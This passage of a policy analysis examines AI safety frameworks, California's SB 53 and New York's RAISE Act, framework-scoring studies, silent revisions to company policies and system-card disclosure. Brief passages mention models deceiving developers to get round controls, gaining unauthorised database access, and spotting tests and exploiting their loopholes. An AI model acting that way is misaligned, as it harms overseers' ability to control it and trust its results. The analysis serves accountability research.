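The legislature left the content of the promises to the companies. The Act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but sets no minimum threshold, test or safeguard. A company could comply with a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. Because a company can be penalised for breaking a firm promise, its lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create legal exposure, but argue that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. That is right, but a company still chooses how much exposure to accept when it decides how firm to make its commitments.

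The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a *material modification*, which the Act does not define, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is weaker than Article X of the GATT, which requires rules to be published before they are enforced. As the Act is worded, a Californian developer can apparently use its new framework for up to 30 days before publishing it, and it never has to share a draft.

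#### Reports at release

The Act requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report is mostly a fact sheet with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

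Tamarind's system card would probably comply with the Act, because it summarises the test and truthfully reports the score, and the Act doesn't require a developer to report how long the model had for each task. The security researcher who wanted to know about the one-hour limit could ask the developer, since every report must include "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate" with it. An email address would presumably be enough, and the Act doesn't entitle her to a reply.

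A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years, so investigators can compare the two versions during that time. This improves on the Seoul commitments, which had similar exceptions but did not require developers to keep the unredacted text.

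#### Reports to the state

Some reports go only to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for disasters. The Act creates four kinds of document in all:

| Document | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; material modifications within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | Before or at deployment | Anyone |
| Summary of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
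| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's public records law does not apply to the two confidential kinds of report, although officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the Office must also publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information. Members of the public can report incidents too. The Office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

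#### False statements and employees

The Act prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Enforcement still depends on someone discovering that a statement is false, and the company's employees are the people most likely to know.

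The Act therefore protects *covered employees*, whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and send the person who raised one a monthly update on the investigation. The Act does not entitle outside researchers to any response.

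A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

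### New York's version

A 2026 amendment weakened New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving a limit of $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

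New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law, most of all in its reporting deadline. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the New York State Senate's text, the framework must also describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten topics, which may make it harder to rely on generalities. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will run the scheme and have the power to make rules.

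Large frontier developers will also have to file a statement naming three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving enquiries from government bodies. This is a little like the WTO's enquiry points, but the New York clause covers only questions from governments and doesn't require anyone to answer them.

### How clear the commitments are

Both laws hold companies to what they have written, so how much they write matters. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed an early way to judge frameworks, when only four companies had published one. Graders mark a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, which 21 indicators make more concrete. The transparency criterion concerns whether outsiders can understand what the commitments entail and the reasons for them. Other criteria cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable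 if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether third parties scrutinise it.

Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real frameworks, and the grades in their paper are only samples. They suggest that graders could use surveys, workshops or audits. Surveys may be good enough for judging whether a text is clear, because any careful reader can judge that. Audits seem much the best of the three for judging whether a company will comply, because auditors would have access to confidential information and key staff. The rubric gives little guidance on what a good commitment would look like, so a company with a D for transparency might not know how to get a B.

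Stelling and colleagues, researchers at the risk management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded "we will" score higher than those worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked all of it for consistency.

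Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The totals barely reflect openness, because the three criteria on reporting to outsiders together make up only 1.25 percent of them. The table shows percentage scores for those three criteria and for a fourth, on whether the company commits to consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable.

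| Developer | Total | Disclosing risks to the public | Describing governance | Sharing information with peers and governments | Consulting on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 75 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 75 | 75 | 10 | 0 |
| G42 | 24 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 0 |
| Meta | 21 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 25 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 75 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
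| Amazon | 18 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 75 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Magic | 11 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Naver | 10 | 10 | 75 | 10 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 0 |

Most companies scored reasonably well on disclosure, but almost all scored zero on consultation. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent there for mentioning outside research and industry forums. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. A company may consult people without having promised to, but the promises are nearly all about publishing information rather than two-way communication.

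Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limits. They read only the frameworks, so a company with good private practices but a thin document would score poorly, and one that ignored its own excellent document would score well. xAI has one of the four top scores for public disclosure, although it released Grok 4 without a model card. Raters who consider a wider range of evidence reach different results. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

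Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores in the table, but Anthropic's is already out of date and OpenAI's may soon be. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic has revised the policy several more times since, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. The scores for xAI and Google DeepMind do take account of new versions published during the study.

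Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. The vague wording may suit learning, since nobody yet knows the best way to manage these risks, but it makes accountability harder because a regulator can't easily show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

### One commitment in detail

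OpenAI's commitment to publish its test results illustrates the problem, even though it is among the best such commitments. For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to release information about its Preparedness Framework results, including the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations in each category it tracks, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other decisive context. But the framework allows OpenAI to redact or summarise what it publishes.

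The commitment applies to OpenAI as a company and does not name a person or team who must act. This matters little to a court, which can hold the company responsible, but a journalist who wants to know why a report is late has nobody in particular to ask.

The commitment gives no publication date and doesn't define a major deployment. A new flagship model surely counts, but a cheaper version of an old model, or an upgrade that makes a model much better at writing code, might not. OpenAI decides which deployments count. SB 53 fills part of the gap by requiring a report before or at the deployment of any new or substantially modified frontier model. But a model that only OpenAI's own staff use isn't deployed in the Act's sense, so OpenAI needn't tell the public about it.

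Anybody could spot a breach if a report were missing or had no results for one of the categories. A failure to give reasons would be harder to show, because even a bare statement that OpenAI had judged the remaining risk to be acceptable would be a reason of a sort. Leaving out decisive context would be the hardest breach to show. If a rival's launch date had settled the matter, for example, outsiders would have to read the minutes or emails to learn that the report had omitted it. The permission to summarise adds to the difficulty, because a reader cannot tell whether a summary is fair without the original.

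Anyone can complain in public or write to California's Attorney General, but the commitment doesn't entitle them to an answer. The Act would protect an OpenAI employee who had seen the emails and went to the Attorney General if her job involved dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Otherwise she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Before 2026, the main consequence of OpenAI failing to comply with its own framework would have been bad publicity. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But the Preparedness Framework may not be the document that counts, because OpenAI also has its Frontier Governance Framework for the new laws. Anthropic published a similar compliance document in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its main policy. A company with two such documents could argue that the law binds it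 only to the one it wrote for compliance. The Act's definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, looks broad enough to cover both. Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

A more testable commitment need not be much longer. OpenAI could promise that, on the day it gives customers access to any new model, the head of its Safety Advisory Group will publish the score, the number of attempts and the time allowed for every test, and will mark and explain each redaction. An outsider could then check most of this with a calendar and a list of tests, though not whether the scores were accurate.

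### The case for starting with publication

The best defence of laws like SB 53 is that they are meant as a beginning. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. They describe an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that regulates early may get stuck with bad rules, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A publication law lets a government act before it knows what the right rules are. The government trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies the power to check what the companies claim. Later laws can draw on what everyone has learned.

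This argument is good where nobody knows what the right rule would be. If California had written a particular biology test into law in 2025, developers might now have to run an obsolete test. Stelling and colleagues' results partly support the argument. A hypothetical company that adopted every developer's best commitments would score only 39 percent on risk analysis, perhaps because the methods don't exist yet. But it would score 75 percent on governance, where the actual median is 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so a legislature doesn't need years of AI evidence to require them of AI developers.

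SB 53 gives the state limited means to verify what developers report. The state receives summaries that the developers write, reviews their incident reports, hears from employees and can sue. The Act does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a developer's records, and it does not require an independent audit. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but the Act does not require it to use them. If an official asks what a company left out of a quarterly summary, the Act does not require the company to reply.

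Singer and colleagues call the Act "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. It covers harm on a catastrophic scale, and death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues report that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. Access of that kind would probably not have to be reported under the Act if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

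Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works for Anthropic, another for the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and says that all three finished their work on it before moving. Readers may want to know that some of the people recommending trust in the companies went on to work for them, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

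Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and Singer and colleagues say it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A state that copies the Act will adopt its publication duties but no duty to answer the public's questions, unless its legislators add one.

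## Changing a published framework

A large developer that breaks its published framework can now face a penalty in California, but it can avoid the penalty by changing the framework first. Suppose Tamarind has promised to test every new model for cyberattack risks, but finds the tests slow and expensive. Skipping one would break that promise. If Tamarind first changes "every new model" to "major new models", it can skip the tests on other models without breaking its framework, and a journalist who downloads only the new version will have no reason to suspect that the promise was weakened.

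The change might also be sensible. Perhaps Tamarind's small models never came near the threshold, and its testers now have more time for the large ones. But outsiders can judge that only if they know the sentence changed. Stelling and colleagues noticed that xAI and Google DeepMind had both weakened some commitments, or made them less specific, without a clear justification. They wrote that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can hardly tell adaptation from weakening.

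In *Silent Revision*, a preprint from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) tried to measure how much of this a reader could learn from what the companies publish about their revisions.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers, nine related documents, and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies had released more than one labelled version, for a total of 19 revisions. For five of these, all Anthropic's, the company published a *redline*, a copy of the text with every deletion and insertion marked. Six came with an itemised list of changes and four with a prose explanation, usually a blog post. For the remaining four, all xAI's, the company published none of these. Zhu traced twelve revisions in full, including eight that had a list or a prose explanation and all four of xAI's.

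Zhu compared the old and new versions commitment by commitment, and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each old commitment, or moved it to another document. Commitments with no counterpart in the old version counted as additions. A change was *material* if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow. Replacing "will" with "may" is a material change, but renumbering the thresholds is not. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another.

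For each material change, Zhu then considered what somebody would learn from the company's explanation alone:

- The change is *announced* if she would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Tamarind might write that it will now test only major models.
- It is *partly announced* if she would learn which commitment or kind of commitment had changed, but not how. Tamarind might write that it has updated its approach to cyber testing.
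- It is *silent* if nothing in the explanation would lead her to it.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the explanation does not identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the "Beta" framework it had published in December 2023 and listed its changes in twelve numbered items. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI had announced 18, had partly announced 14 and had not announced 10. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 24/42, or 0.57, if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate), and 10/42, or 0.24, if they do not (the lenient rate).

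OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, a major concession that it announced as item 11 in its list of changes. The list omits other changes. For example, OpenAI promised in the Beta version to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models at release, so that more people could test them in depth. The new version keeps only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items mentions this, so someone who read only the list would have thought the promise of access still stood.

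### What the counts show

| Revision | Items listed | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 11 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 3 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 12 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 3 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
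| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 7 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 6 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 3 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 51 | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Across the eight revisions, the strict rate is 64 percent (95 percent interval 59 to 69) and the lenient rate is 30 percent (26 to 35). These totals exclude xAI's revisions because the company gave no explanations to measure. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent.

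Partly announced changes make up a third of the total. One example is Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Under version 3.0, progress must accelerate substantially "from historical rates". DeepMind announced only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new version drops the years that fixed the baseline and the word "can". Without "can", a model that could double the pace of research doesn't reach the threshold until somebody has used it to speed research up. DeepMind could fairly argue that dropping the 2x is immaterial, since it was only an example and Zhu's rules treat a change to an example as immaterial unless it alters the rule.

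Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 percent, interval 70 to 80) loosened a commitment by weakening, removing or relocating it. Companies also added 173 commitments. Counting these additions, slightly under half of all material changes were loosenings, so the frameworks are not simply shrinking.

Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70 percent of them were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu suggests that organisations describe what they add and say less about what they loosen, but draws no conclusion about anyone's intentions. On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears (33 percent against 30), because companies were about as likely to omit a strengthening altogether as a weakening. When they weakened something, though, they more often named the subject without making the direction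 clear, as DeepMind did. The statistical test behind the strict comparison (p = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although Zhu avoids relying on that test elsewhere because changes cluster within revisions. The pattern holds in seven of the eight revisions, but in some of them it rests on only two or four strengthenings.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu is the only person who coded the commitments. A Claude model did the first pass on all 710, Zhu reviewed 244 individually and a sample of the rest, and more Claude models ran the later checks. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study, although its revisions did not come out much better than the others'. The models' coding agreed well with Zhu's on which changes were material. But on whether changes were announced, partly announced or silent, two of the models scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect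 agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

Re-examining the disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53 percent to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 percent to 64 percent. The strict rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers it to 49 percent. The evidence suggests that readers cannot properly identify about half to two-thirds of the changes, but a sample of twelve revisions by seven companies is too small for a much more precise estimate.

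Companies sometimes change a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine cases of this, most of them trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with another version 1.1 that no longer covered models that match but do not exceed the most capable ones, so the version number alone does not show which commitments a copy contains.

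### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026 made the most material changes of any revision in the table and dropped the company's pledge to pause.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would strengthen its safeguards whenever a model reached a capability threshold. If it couldn't do so immediately, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the risk was theft, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any model as capable as one that needed the stricter security standard, until that standard was in place.

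Under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit" to following alone. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in only two situations. Both concern what it calls highly capable models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If there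 is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures match theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite.

Anthropic (2026) publicly explained that it made this change partly because the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Governments had been slow to act, and some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. Version 3.0 also argues that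 if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive made the same point to TIME and saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, were more sympathetic. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should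 push harder for regulation. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not fulfill.

Williams and Freund point out that the footnote had always made the old commitments conditional, and that Anthropic did not correct people who believed otherwise. But the condition was that a rival had behaved recklessly or was about to, and Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.0 that the race it fears "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic rewrote the rule before the exception applied. The old policy allowed this too, because the board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. Anthropic arguably kept to the letter of its policy, but people who had relied on the pledge discovered that it lasted only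 as long as Anthropic wanted it to.

The pledge had begun to weaken earlier. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The narrower promise to pause training survived until 2026, but in the list of changes for version 2.0, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening.

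### What Anthropic's explanation left out

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, which explains the main ideas well but does not list the differences. Zhu counts more than 14,000 words in Anthropic's account of the revision, but classes 27 of the 86 material changes as silent and another 31 as only partly announced.

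One of the silent changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, whose only entry was sophisticated cyberattacks. GovAI noticed that the new policy no longer refers to cyber operations, or to radiological and nuclear weapons, and that Anthropic doesn't explain why. Cyber capabilities were still a serious concern six months later, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. Zhu also found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without saying so in the announcement. That document lists its changes, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the list against them.

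Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under that threshold, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, the two-years-in-one test.

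When a company removes a limit just as its models are getting close to it, readers need a specific explanation, and Anthropic's announcement offered only a general one about ambiguous thresholds. There may be innocent reasons for the removal. The old threshold may have been too vague to use, and Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that burdensome thresholds gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached one. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its new risk reports may cover some of the same dangers.

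### A duty to list every change

The main defence of such revisions is that safety frameworks have to adapt. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and nobody could have written a framework in 2023 that would suit the models of 2026. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one forced its teams to rush. Because Anthropic disclosed both the delay and the change, outsiders can debate whether the extension allowed more careful testing or just relaxed a deadline the company had missed.

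Companies' need to adapt is therefore a good reason to let them change their frameworks, but not to let them leave changes out of their explanations. SB 53 requires companies to justify a material modification within 30 days, and a European code requires them to record how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy either with a general account of its thinking. Across the revisions in the table, the strict rate was 60 percent before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent afterwards, but there are too few revisions to show whether the law made a difference. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text.

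Such an entry can be short. When Meta stopped promising to withhold models at its High threshold, it recorded in its change log that the measure had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In June 2026, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest in a public test and adopted general criteria for acceptable risk instead, without publishing an explanation. A long explanation does not replace a list of changes. DeepMind's 358 words on version 3.1 left a smaller share of changes unidentified than Anthropic's 14,000 on version 3.0, although DeepMind had far fewer changes to explain.

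Under the proposal, the company would decide which changes were material, so it could leave out the awkward ones, although anyone with both versions could spot the omissions. A more serious problem is that having to publish a list of its retreats gives a company a reason to make fewer promises, or to write them so vaguely that it never needs to change them.

A redline marks every change, so the publisher doesn't have to decide which changes are material. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, it published a redline and two short prose descriptions. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments. All five were visible in the redline, but the prose fully identified only three. Anthropic said its smaller edits were for "style and clarity", but one change that it did not describe altered which internal models a risk report must cover.

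But a redline does not show which edits matter, whether they strengthen or weaken the framework, or why the company made them. Six of the fifteen marked passages in this one were editorial, and readers had to work out the direction of two of the five material changes themselves. A redline would have been much less useful for version 3.0, a complete rewrite for which Anthropic did not publish one. Almost all of the old text would be crossed out and almost all of the new text marked as inserted, and readers would still have to match the old commitments to the new ones. A redline also cannot show that a deleted commitment survives in another document.

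A list and a redline also both reach readers only after the company has decided. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new policy before changes took effect, while version 3.0 lets it publish on the day they take effect. Neither rule gives outsiders time to object, unlike the WTO's 60-day comment period for trade officials. After version 3.0 came out, readers told Anthropic that two passages were unclear, and it rewrote them for version 3.1. If those readers had seen a draft, they could have objected to losing the pause pledge while Anthropic could still change its mind.

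## Reporting what a company actually did

A developer could publish every revision to its framework with the changes marked, and outsiders still could not tell whether it had followed any version. To hold it accountable, they also need reports on what it did. AI developers publish three main kinds: system cards, risk reports and incident disclosures.

### Who writes the reports, and when

The developer writes the system card and normally publishes it when releasing the model. Its own staff run most of the tests, sometimes with help from outside testers. The card describes one model at one moment, so readers learn little about the months when only employees used the model, or about what customers did with it later.

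Anthropic's risk reports cover part of that gap. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, the company assesses its models' risks periodically instead of only at release, and the reports also cover some models, chosen by Anthropic, that only its staff use.

Companies publish incident disclosures when they discover that something has gone wrong and decide to make it public. The incident reports that California requires go to the state, not the public. OpenAI voluntarily described six incidents in September 2026, and Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* noted that the industry had no common standard for such disclosures.

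Anthropic also publishes threat reports about customers who misuse its models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes the September edition, which included the case of a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and other developers can use such cases to look for the same pattern. The cases also show that Anthropic caught some misuse, but not how much it missed. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to decide whom each report is for and which decisions it should inform. This is close to Bovens's requirement that an account be addressed to a specific forum, although even a well-chosen audience can lack the right to question a report's publisher.

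### One commitment and its evidence

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when version 2.2 of its policy was still in force. It therefore had to judge whether the model had reached the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. The model is a good one to trace because Anthropic found that judgement difficult.

In the system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It had tested the model on research and programming tasks that a computer can mark, but the model did so well on most of them that the tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Low scores would have been good evidence that the model could not replace a researcher, but high scores are harder to interpret because a researcher's job also includes long, vague projects that can't be marked automatically.

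Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen of its own staff. None thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools.

A reader can tell from the card that Anthropic considered the threshold, reached a conclusion, and admitted that the conclusion rested more on opinion than on test scores. In Fox's terms, that is clear transparency. The reader can also see the weaknesses, since only sixteen people answered and all of them worked for a company that would have had more to do if they had said yes. But she cannot ask them how they had used the model or what they would have counted as a replacement. Later in February, Anthropic dropped the threshold, so it no longer has to answer the question in later reports.

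Test results have become weaker evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Even an honest system card can therefore understate the danger. Outsiders also have few other results to compare it with. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing.

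### Cards that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. A card followed about three weeks later, after members of the public had started using the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was better than its predecessors at writing code. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would therefore not get a separate system card. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, then published one about six weeks later.

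Google and OpenAI each explained the absence by citing a category that the company itself applied. If a developer decides which releases are experimental and which models are at the frontier, it also decides when its promise to report takes effect. SB 53 removes some of this discretion by defining frontier models. But the Act's definition of "deploy" excludes making a model available mainly for development or evaluation, so a company might still argue that an experimental release is not a deployment.

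### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Noticing that a card is missing is easier than judging how much a published one contains. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored the largest developers on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100.

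The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They include whether the company discloses its top five sources of licensed training data, whether it publishes the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests, and whether it discloses major security incidents involving the model. A company can get a point for admitting that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The researchers then sent each company its provisional scores and invited a reply.

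IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. The indicators fall into three groups:

| Group | Indicators | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: data, labour and computing power used to build the model | 34 | 9.2 | 0 | 34 |
| Model: its properties, capabilities, risks and release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 | 28 |
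| Downstream: use, monitoring, policies and accountability | 36 | 17.8 | 7 | 33 |

Companies did best on downstream matters, with about half of the available points, and worst on upstream ones, with about a quarter. Within these groups, they were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how that use affects the economy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, adds that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

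Most companies publish many safety test results, but they often explain too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

#### Has disclosure got worse?

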